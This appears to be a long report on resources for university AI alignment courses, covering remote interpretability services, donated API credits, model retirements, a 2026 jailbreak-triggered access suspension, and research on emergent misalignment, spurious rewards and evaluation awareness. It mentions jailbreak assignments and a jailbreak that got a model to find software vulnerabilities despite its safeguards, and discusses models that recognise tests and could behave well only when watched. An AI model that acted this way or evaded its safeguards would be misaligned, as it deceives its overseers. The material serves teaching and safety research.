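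Another exercise compares models of different sizes. Students prompt a model with "I used to be a banker, but I lost" and check whether it continues with "interest", first with no context and then after two other puns about jobs. They repeat this on larger models, looking for the size at which the model starts to complete the pun and the layer at which "interest" emerges. With NDIF's usual models, a class could go from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion by choosing another item from a menu. The Austin course, which had only Colab Pro, could not offer its students models that large.

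These materials show that the exercises exist and fit into a class meeting. They contain no information on how often the service failed or how much the students learned, although the university invited the students to take part in a study of learning outcomes. The teams also had mentors from the lab that built the tools, which other classes will not have. NDIF offers outsiders workshops and an online forum with over 1,200 members. An alignment instructor can also start from the NNsight tutorial that Callum McDougall wrote for ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers.

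### The European pilot

The best evidence on running such a service for outsiders comes from *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), which describes a European version of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team set it up as part of a master's programme and tested it from 12 May to 25 June 2025 on one server with eight 48 GB A6000 GPUs. From 29 applicants, they chose 16 researchers from seven countries, partly for their interpretability experience and partly because their experiments would fit on the hardware.

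Use grew slowly at first, then steeply, reaching more than 700 requests on the busiest day in late June. The server completed most of them, but models sometimes froze and some experiments stopped partway. Users also complained that downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. At about 15 MB per second, it would take that long to download every layer's activations from an 8-billion-parameter model for a thousand 100-token prompts, so some of these users may have saved more activations than they needed.

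The server also wasted a good deal of its memory, because two models could not share a GPU.

| Model | Memory for parameters | GPUs assigned | Memory on those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

The three models' parameters filled about 40 per cent of the memory. Activations need some of the rest, but GPT-2 small could have shared a GPU with another model, leaving a whole GPU free.

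Participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half thought it had saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more. Those shares are consistent with six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The respondents were also specialists who had applied for access because they needed it, so their opinion of the software is useful but a poor guide to how a class of beginners would manage with it.

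A class would also put much more load on the server. If 60 students each send one request a minute during a two-hour lab, the server receives 7,200 requests, ten times as many as eDIF handled on its busiest day. A server that processes requests one at a time keeps up easily if each takes half a second, but at two seconds each it needs four hours to process them all. Students can reduce the load by putting many prompts into one request.

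### What a class still has to find elsewhere

Training is the largest gap. NNsight can express training loops and changes to a model's parameters, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, and NDIF protects the shared model by giving each user a copy of any parameters they want to change. But NDIF describes itself as an inference service, and its site does not offer fine-tuning, unsurprisingly, since training would tie up GPUs that other people are waiting for. In the European pilot, users missed support for dictionary learning, which trains a second, smaller network to break activations into simpler parts.

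A class that studies emergent misalignment therefore has to fine-tune its model on another machine, and it is then difficult to get the result into NDIF. NDIF offers to load models on demand, including checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), but an instructor should ask well in advance whether it will load one that a student made last week. LoRA might avoid this problem. The added matrices for a rank-8 LoRA on Llama 3 8B take up only about 9 MB, so a student could in principle send them with the request and add their effect at each layer of the original model. The course staff would have to test this before putting it in an assignment.

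The instructor could also run a private NDIF server, because NDIF publishes the software. Renting one A100 for the original 7-billion-parameter model and another for the misaligned version would cost $5.56 for a two-hour class at Runpod's June 2026 price. Every student could then patch activations from one model into the other. The installation work is harder to estimate. Heithoff and colleagues found NDIF's instructions easy to follow on their own server, but had to rewrite much of the setup for a university cluster in Erlangen. That cluster did not allow Docker, the packaging system NDIF relied on, and it ended every job after a fixed time, while an NDIF server has to stay on.

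NDIF's site does not mention reserved capacity for classes either. On Chameleon an instructor can book GPUs for the week before a deadline, but NDIF's users all share whatever is running. Only one machine can hold the largest models, so a fault there would stop every exercise that uses them. It seems sensible to use NDIF for supervised labs and open-ended projects, and to give students several days' grace on anything graded. The eDIF team planned booking slots and a quota for each user, either of which would help.

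A fallback takes little work to prepare, since the same notebook can run a small model in Colab if the service is down. The staff should test both versions, because Bau showed in a GitHub bug report that NDIF returned arrays with one dimension fewer than the same code produced locally. This difference can crash a beginner's program or, worse, make it select the wrong token without raising an error. The developers may have fixed it since. The three dots in the example program make the code work either way.

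The choice of models is especially narrow for alignment work. Closed models are unavailable unless their developers adopt something like NDIF, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage them to do. Participants in the European pilot asked for Qwen and Gemma, two open-weight families that NDIF does not advertise on its pages. The Llama models on its front page are the base versions, which lack the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. A class studying where refusals come from needs the Instruct version of Llama or another model with that training, such as gpt-oss-20B, and the instructor should check that NDIF has it loaded before handing out the assignment.

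## Whether courses can depend on donated access

Testing a closed model through its API costs money, and several companies give researchers or classes credits to cover it. Supporters argue that the credits let students work with current models, which no department could supply itself because the developers keep the parameters private. The Harvard group that tried to stop chatbots from confirming delusions needed four frontier models, which a university cluster could not have provided. Other computing resources can end just as donated credits can, as Duke's teaching cluster did.

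Critics reply that a syllabus should not depend on something a donor can withdraw, as Google did when it closed Colab Pro for Education to new users. Some also worry that a course with close ties to a company will be less critical of it.

### What the programmes offer

Two of the main programmes support whole classes. In *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab announced teaching grants of $250 per student for its fine-tuning service. That is more than the roughly $180 per student that Harvard was prepared to reimburse, and students can spend it on an assignment or their own projects. Early grants went to a Stanford class on language models and a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning. A language processing course at Duke also has one, according to the university's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke*.

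Google gives classes up to $50 in cloud credits per student and $100 per member of the teaching staff. Fifty dollars would cover most of a term of labs like Bowie State's. Google says that students have 16 weeks to redeem the credits and that for-profit institutions cannot apply.

The other offers are for research. OpenAI gives up to $1,000 through its Researcher Access Program and is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. Alignment is the first topic it lists, but the programme's description does not mention classes. An instructor could propose a replication study, and should state in the application that students would carry it out. In a class of 60, $1,000 comes to about $17 each, or enough to grade the emergent misalignment exercise twelve times.

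Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, the closest match in subject, gives free API credits for AI safety and alignment research. Anthropic's larger AI for Science programme mainly supports biology but also accepts computer science. Anthropic describes awards of up to $20,000 for six months, and *Expanding support for scientists* later raised the limit to $50,000 per project.

Google offers Gemini credits and higher rate limits through its Gemini Academic Program. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* doesn't state how much credit is available, and Google reserves the right to remove the credits at its discretion. The programme was still running in June 2026, when Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied the page. Google also offers cloud credits for research, worth up to $5,000 for faculty and $1,000 a year for PhD students. Master's students cannot apply for these, according to Google's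 *Application guidelines*.

| Programme | Amount | Who can apply | Open to a class? | Decision | Credits last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker teaching grants | $250 per student | Instructors | Yes | Usually within a week | Sized for one course |
| Google Cloud teaching credits | Up to $50 per student | Faculty | Yes | Up to 15 business days | 12 months from start of course |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Not mentioned | Quarterly review, then 4 to 6 weeks | 12 months |
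| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $20,000, later $50,000 | Researchers at research institutions | For research projects | Monthly review | 6 months |
| Gemini Academic Program | Not stated | Faculty, staff and PhD students | For research projects | Monthly review | At Google's discretion |

The companies' largest recent offers are for individual researchers. OpenAI is offering free ChatGPT access to 100,000 of them, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a principal investigator has to request them and can add only lab members.

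### Fitting an award into a term

OpenAI's timetable is the hardest to plan around. The company reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review. An instructor who applies in time for the June review should have the credits by mid-August. One who applies in July has to wait for the September review and may not receive them until late October or November, when an autumn class has only a few weeks left.

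Some applicants for donated credits have waited without knowing what was happening. In *Researcher Access Program application*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports being awarded $5,000 in credits on 27 August. The credits had not arrived by 16 September, when the user wrote to the company, and the user later received only automated replies. *How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?* describes a PhD student who applied for Gemini credits and could not find out the status of the application or whom to ask. Two complaints don't show how common such delays are, but an instructor should wait until the credits are in the account before announcing an assignment that depends on them.

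Expiry dates matter less for a single term, since even Anthropic's six months is long enough. But a six-month award that arrives in August expires in February, so a spring class needs a new one. OpenAI does not extend its credits or transfer them to another institution, so a course may lose its funding if the instructor changes jobs midyear.

Donated credits can also require a payment card. OpenAI asks researchers on its free tier to register a card before they can get higher rate limits, and places a temporary $5 hold on it. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), Google requires customers on its prepaid Gemini plan to add money before they can use promotional credits. These sums are small, but staff should pay them through a course account rather than ask each student for a card.

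### Retired models

Donated credits buy the same service that other customers pay for, so a class with a grant is just as exposed to changes in that service. Companies regularly retire old models. Anthropic switched off Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, and Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that calls to them would fail. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gave 23 July as the shutdown date for a group of OpenAI models. Summer shutdowns rarely interrupt a class, but they break last year's notebooks. OpenAI has also set 11 December 2026 as the last day for two dated versions of GPT-5, according to the forum thread *Clarification needed*, and many students will be finishing their final projects that week.

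In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A 15-week term lasts 105 days, so a model that works when students receive the syllabus could be gone before they hand in their projects. Instructors can usually avoid this because Anthropic publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each current model. Several of those dates fall in June or September 2027, after a spring class would have ended. Anthropic also acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they use for comparisons. It has promised to keep the parameters and hopes to offer old models again, but that does not help a student who needs a retired model now to repeat last year's experiment.

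An undated model name, such as "gpt-5-mini", can be worse for coursework than the name of a retired model, because the company may point it at a newer model. A retired model produces an error, but after a switch to a newer model the student's program keeps running and its results change for no visible reason. Students should use the dated name and record it with every answer.

Companies withdraw tools as well as models. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that its Evals dashboard and API, which customers used to run and score tests, would close on 30 November. A course that relied on them for grading had the summer to move its assignments. If it did not, it would have lost its grading system shortly before the end of term.

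OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, according to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on its forum. One user asks whether an existing fine-tuned model will still run after its base model retires. The closure is a serious loss for anyone teaching emergent misalignment, since researchers had used the service to produce the effect in closed GPT models. Students will not be able to repeat those experiments at any price, though they can still repeat the ones on open-weight models.

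### Rate limits at the deadline

Providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send each minute. Google applies its Gemini limits to each project rather than each key, according to its *Rate limits*. Separate keys therefore help staff track spending but do not give students more capacity. Gemini's limits also depend partly on how much the customer has already spent, which puts a new course account at a disadvantage.

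In the worked exercise, 20 groups each grade 800 answers from each of four models, which takes 64,000 requests. If the whole class shares one project limited to 20 requests a minute, the figure Google uses as an example, grading takes 53 hours. If each group has its own project with the same limit, it takes about two hours and 40 minutes. Instructors should look up the actual limit for their account and model before setting the deadline and, if the limit is low, assign groups different days. Donated credit does not shorten the grading time unless it comes with a higher limit, as it can in the Gemini Academic Program.

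### Usage policies and adversarial testing

Alignment students often have to do things that a provider's usage policy discourages, such as writing jailbreaks and sending harmful requests. OpenAI supports responsible safety research but still holds grant recipients to its usage policies. If it suspends an account by mistake, the researcher can appeal through the help centre.

Anthropic deals with the question more directly in its AI for Science terms, which give no exemption for red-teaming. Its staff act when the rate of violations in an organisation's prompts reaches a certain level. The External Researcher Access Program has very similar wording. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share one account and divide the credits. This is convenient for a class, but one group's violations could get everyone suspended. Course staff should review the prompts in advance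 and ask Anthropic in writing whether the exercise is acceptable.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that company access programmes cannot replace protection for independent researchers. It warns that companies may favour researchers who share the companies' values, and that restricting access protects companies from bad publicity but harms the public. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, independent researchers at the time of the study had to choose between waiting for an unresponsive access programme and risking the loss of their accounts. The findings cover models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so some policies may have improved since.

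One improvement is HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from terms that would restrict it and agrees not to take legal action over such research. The promise covers research reported to the company while its programme is active. A jailbreak assignment could meet that condition if students submit their findings, and writing such reports is a useful skill to learn.

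Even with permission, students cannot study a model's internals through donated API access, although Gemini can return token probabilities. Anthropic's research credits do not cover fine-tuning either. Tinker does allow it, and the models it trains are open-weight. If the grant ends, students can run the same base model on another machine, so instructors should have them download the weights they train as well.

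### The withdrawal of June 2026

A company can also be forced to withdraw donated access for reasons outside its control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

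The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, who defended the order, compared the jailbreak to making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

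Few classes can have lost much, because the two models were only three days old, many courses had finished for the summer, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. In the middle of a term, 19 days without access would have affected two or three weekly meetings. A US class with international students would have had trouble even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, because the order would have cut off only some of the students.

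The service also changed while it was unavailable. Anthropic added a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported jailbreak, and acknowledged that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. A student who measured how often Fable 5 refused coding requests on 11 June and again on 2 July could get two different rates from the same model. If the student's program ignored the notices, it would also record some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

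A second provider would have helped less than expected, at least for the newest models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted customers, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In October the government had still not published its framework for such cases, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it remained unclear which models the framework covered. Instructors therefore cannot easily plan for the next restriction.

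Paying customers also lost access to Fable 5, so a larger course budget would not have prevented that loss, nor would it have prevented the retirement of Claude Opus 4. Both are reasons to be careful with closed models, whether access is bought or donated. Donors can also decline to renew their gifts, and a department can at least keep some money in reserve for that.

### Influence on what courses teach

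Harvard's course is the best-documented case of close ties between an alignment class and a company. Barak also works at OpenAI, and Harvard published a conflict-of-interest notice on the course page. The notice said the course would discuss models from several providers and encouraged students to use several in their work. Students with concerns could go to Barak, the other staff or the engineering school's administration. Barak added that the course would be a success if its graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

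In an online discussion of the course, one reader welcomed it but saw a risk in its closeness to OpenAI. The reader considered OpenAI's stated aim of building AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones, extremely dangerous, and worried that courses like this one would dismiss such dangers and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies. A second reader was less troubled by the connection, provided that the instructor told students how controversial it is to work for a leading AI company. This reader thought it a bigger problem that people with stronger safety concerns rarely get to teach such courses because computer science departments seldom hire them.

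The schedule partly addresses the first objection. Harvard devoted the whole session of 9 October to recursive self-improvement, with readings on how quickly it might happen and an essay titled *The Case Against the Singularity*. Another session covered scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. But a list of topics can't show how the class discussed OpenAI's own plans.

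The choice of speakers gives more reason for concern. Of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, and the other two came from the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. None came from a university, a government or a group that campaigns against the companies. Students named the guests as a highlight in a survey by the staff, but many also wanted more time to question them and more encouragement to challenge disputed claims. The schedule documents the imbalance, but any effect on what students think of the companies is only suspected. The imbalance may simply reflect the fact that much of the leading research on these topics happens inside companies.

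Donations clearly affect which tools students learn. Tinker's teaching grants are for classes that use Tinker, and Google says it intends its teaching credits to help students learn to use the cloud. A course that accepts either will spend some of its time on the donor's product. This is a fairly small drawback if the skills transfer to other tools, as they do when students fine-tune an open-weight model.

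Some terms also let a donor block publication. Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, separately from its teaching grants. The *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require recipients to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions the company. This report has no record of the company refusing anyone. But a student who used such a grant and found a flaw in Tinker would need the company's permission to publish it, so instructors should get that condition removed before using the grant for class projects.

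Funding from philanthropies can also come with an agenda. In the same discussion of Harvard's course, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to apply for help with running a version of it. The funder might pay administrative costs. Such support would reduce a course's dependence on AI companies, but could also spread one syllabus and one set of speakers to many universities. Public disclosure is a sensible minimum for either kind of gift. Universities may also have their own rules. *Eligibility for United States* treats Google's free faculty training as a donation to the institution, and Google asks to be told if accepting it would stop its parent company from selling to the university.

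### Designing a fallback

A course can accept donated access without depending on it. For each graded task, staff should prepare a version that uses an open-weight model and a machine they know they can get.

| Task | With donated access | If access stops |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing refusals across companies | Live requests to several closed models | Answers that staff saved before term |
| Jailbreak contest | A current closed model | An open-weight chat model on a course machine |
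| Grading answers | A commercial model | An open-weight judge, with students checking a sample |
| Replicating emergent misalignment | Tinker | LoRA on a rented A100 or Kaggle |
| Probes and activation patching | Not available through an ordinary API | An open-weight model from the start |

Saved outputs are the cheapest protection against losing donated access. Before term, staff can send the assignment's prompts to each closed model and store the answers with the dated model name, the settings and the full instructions. They should save many answers to each prompt, since students need to see how much a model's answers vary. Even 64,000 answers of 512 tokens take up about 130 MB. Saved answers are enough for practising grading and comparing models, but students cannot use them to try a new jailbreak or ask a follow-up question.

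The jailbreak contest can use an open-weight model instead, and no company can suspend the class for attacking a copy on the university's own machine. But students would lose the chance to test the classifiers that companies place around their models, which are an important part of Fable 5's defence. It therefore makes sense to base the grade on the open-weight version and use donated access for a live demonstration or an optional project.

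Having a second provider still helps with ordinary failures, such as a retired model or a suspended account. Switching is easy if the starter code keeps the provider and model name in one settings file. The staff should send ten test prompts to both providers every week, because an untested fallback may have stopped working. Changing the judge model halfway through an experiment would spoil the comparison, so a group that has to switch judges should regrade all its answers with the new one.

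A 60-student class could receive $15,000 in Tinker credits, but the emergent misalignment exercise costs only about $287 with rented GPUs and a paid judge. A department that sets aside a few hundred dollars can therefore keep the required work going if donated credits end, although open-ended projects would have to shrink.

A university can also buy access centrally and share it out. The University of Oxford holds an OpenAI account under an enterprise agreement and gives researchers up to $50 of use for six months, according to its *API access*. If this were extended to classes, they would not need to apply to a donor each year, though the university would still depend on OpenAI to keep its models running.

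### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Testing the argument about reliability would require knowing what happened to courses that accepted donated access. A study could follow thirty of these courses for three years and record which assignments staff had to change or cancel, and why. It could compare them with courses that paid for the same models. If the paying courses had to change or cancel just as many assignments, the problem would be the use of closed models rather than donated access. The study should also track how often donors renewed their support, which the companies do not publish.

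It would also help to know how much students gain from the newest models. An instructor could test this by randomly assigning half the groups in a class to a current closed model and half to an open-weight one, then giving everyone the same unfamiliar model to evaluate at the end. If both halves did equally well, instructors would have little reason to build a syllabus around donated access.

A donor's influence on a course is hard to measure because instructors who already like a company are more likely to ask for its money. Researchers could have readers compare the course's reading lists, speakers and assignments from before and after its first grant, without telling them which version came first. They could also ask students, at the start and end of term, to assess a safety claim by the donor and a similar claim by a competitor. If the course made students less critical of the donor,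 they should favor the donor's claim more at the end of term than at the start.

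## Whether a few open-weight model families teach the right lessons

Most fallbacks for donated access consist of running an open-weight model on a machine the course controls. The model is usually a small Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and people disagree about how much students can learn from one.

Supporters point out that a small model has the same basic parts as a large one. A student who has learned to train a probe, patch activations or run a controlled fine-tuning experiment at 7 billion parameters can use the same methods at 700 billion. Critics worry that students will draw conclusions that don't hold for other models. An experiment may work only because of how one developer trained its models, and some behaviour that matters for safety may appear only in models too large for a class to run.

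Both could be right, since a method can carry over to other models even when a finding does not. Instructors need to know how often findings from one small model fail to hold in others, and how much it costs to check.

### Why courses choose the same models

Hardware is the first limit on which model families a course can use. A free T4 can hold about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the course needs a family with a good model near that size and preferably some smaller ones for debugging. Qwen 2.5, for example, has models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, as well as larger ones.

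Published work narrows the choice of models further, because an instructor who assigns a replication will normally use the model from the original paper, on which the code already runs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that researchers working on large general-purpose models use Llama most often. Qwen is similarly common in research on reinforcement learning for mathematics.

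Interpretability tools can tie a class to one model family even more tightly. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of pretrained sparse autoencoders (the networks used in dictionary learning) for Gemma 2. Few courses could afford to train a similar set for another family, so a class that wants to use dictionary learning will probably choose Gemma. A class that relies on NDIF will probably choose Llama, because NDIF keeps it loaded.

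The courses described in earlier sections show some of this convergence.

| Course | Models in its exercises, readings or projects |
|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3, several commercial models |
| Northeastern, Neural Mechanics | Llama 3.1 8B, with larger models through NDIF |
| Tel Aviv, Interpretability of Large Language Models | GPT-2 small |
| Charles University, language models | Mistral 7B and others |
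| Oklahoma Christian, summer course | DistilGPT-2, Phi-2, Llama 3.1 |

Only the first three teach alignment or interpretability, and the list is too short to show what courses in general do. Harvard's is the most varied, probably because students chose their own projects and had money to spend on them.

### How far behind the studied models are

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, also surveyed the models that interpretability researchers use. They took the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and kept the 184 from 2019 onward that ran experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

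Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied no model that scored 40 per cent or more, although much better open-weight models were available. In 2019 and 2020 the median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures are rough. Counting only the largest model in each paper makes the field look more up to date than it was, while starting from one review's citations probably favours older, well-known work. Some models had no MMLU score, so the group estimated one from models of similar size. The group also had an interest in finding a gap, since NDIF exists to close it. But a tenfold difference is too large for these problems to account for.

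Later surveys cover other fields and mostly find the same thing. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 scientific papers that cite AI models. By 2024 the average newly built model was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted. Much of that work used image models, so the ratio is weak evidence about language models.

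*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked at papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available on an index where GPT-5 scores 150, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either careful researchers use better models or the estimated dates for the other papers inflate the overall gap.

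*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that by mid-2026, the newest model family named in a study was on average about a year and a half old.

Courses can avoid some of this lag because an instructor can change the model in a notebook between terms, while a paper may take a year to appear. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. But the best open models are very large, so most of the gap between a class's 8-billion-parameter model and the frontier probably comes from the class's hardware rather than its use of open models.

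### When random rewards improve a model

The best-known warning about relying on one family comes from mathematics. In the usual training method, a model answers a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent.

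| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

They repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the bad rewards, but the Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse. Two training methods that other researchers had recently proposed also produced clear gains on Qwen and often none on the other models.

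Part of the explanation is that the Qwen mathematics model often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 per cent when they did not. Training on any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more. But if accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a model that always wrote code would have reached only 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. Training on the coin-toss reward produced nearly twice that gain, so it must have changed something else as well.

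Researchers still disagree about the cause. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and so tends to strengthen whatever the model already did often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave the model reliable gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that when given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 per cent.

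Memorization cannot fully explain these gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that bad rewards also helped a Llama model on two of the paper's tasks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues got gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, using OLMo 2. They compared a copy of the model from the end of its main training with one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more specialized text. When both copies trained on the same answers, written by the later copy, with the same random rewards, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7.

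A family name may therefore be a proxy for something more specific, such as the data used late in a model's training. Results also vary widely between runs. When the later OLMo copy was trained on the earlier one's answers, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but one run went from 13.5 to 80 per cent. A student with time for only one run could find a very large gain or none at all.

Alignment students may credit a reward model for an improvement it didn't cause. Suppose a class builds a reward model for honesty, uses it to train a Qwen model and sees honesty scores rise. The students should repeat the training with random rewards before concluding that their reward model caused the rise. The mathematics result may not extend to honesty, but the extra run would test whether it does, and would take about as much compute as the original.

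### Emergent misalignment across models

Emergent misalignment is a better test case for the dispute because alignment courses already teach it. Supporters of small models can cite Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in 2025 in several model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

The twelve-model study by Schreiber and Goldstein provides contrary evidence. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. Bau (2024) writes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that most academics cannot in practice use models above about 100 billion parameters. If so, few classes could reliably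 reproduce the insecure-code result.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues mostly used bad advice instead of code, and Schreiber and Goldstein applied a stricter test, requiring the model to behave significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Model size also mattered with medical data, where the correlation rose to 0.90. It seems that a small model can show the effect with the right training data, but that its misalignment rate is a poor estimate of a large model's.

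*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the data matters so much. The study covered six Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so training data written as advice resembles them more closely than code does.

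The same study contains the best evidence that one mechanism operates across families. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's activations. Closer questions got more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset and was strongly negative in all of them. A student who found this pattern in one of these models would have learned something true of the others. However, four of the six models were Qwen, so even research across families can rely heavily on one.

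Other findings failed to transfer between datasets within one model. Researchers often look for a "misalignment direction", a pattern in the activations that they can remove to make a model behave better. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment got worse. A class that adds a second model family but keeps one dataset could therefore miss equally important differences between datasets.

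A single misalignment rate can also make two models look more alike than they are. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with one procedure and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different rates for individual behaviours. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The method is still worth copying, and a class could score just two or three behaviours to see whether its models go wrong in the same way.

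### Recognizing a test

Critics of small models are often thinking of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognizes a safety test could behave well only when tested. If this ability appears only in large models, students who work with small ones won't observe it.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises smoothly with model size. The study trained probes on 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The main analysis excluded Qwen because Qwen's results were anomalous.

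Excluding the family that did not fit was risky. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same test set on 11 models, including Qwen, with more sizes per family. The table shows the score for each model's best layer, where 0.5 means the probe did no better than chance and 1 means it separated the prompts perfectly.

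| Family | Probe scores by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.71 (0.5 billion), 0.79 (3 billion), 0.69 (7 billion), 0.75 (14 billion), 0.73 (32 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.76 (2 billion), 0.66 (9 billion), 0.59 (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 (1 billion), 0.69 (3 billion) |

The smallest Llama had the highest score of all. A class that used only Gemma 2 would conclude that larger models are worse at recognizing tests, while a class that used the newer Gemma 3 models from the 2025 study would probably conclude the opposite. This is the clearest case here of students learning the wrong general lesson from one family.

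It is also evidence against the claim that only large models carry the information. But a model may not use the information a probe finds. Llama 3.2 1B had a high probe score but did no better than chance when Manek asked it directly which prompts were tests.

The outputs of small models rarely mention the possibility of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At least 93.9 per cent showed no sign of test awareness, and most of the rest were ambiguous. Clear signs appeared in at most about 0.2 per cent of any model's outputs, or six out of 3,000.

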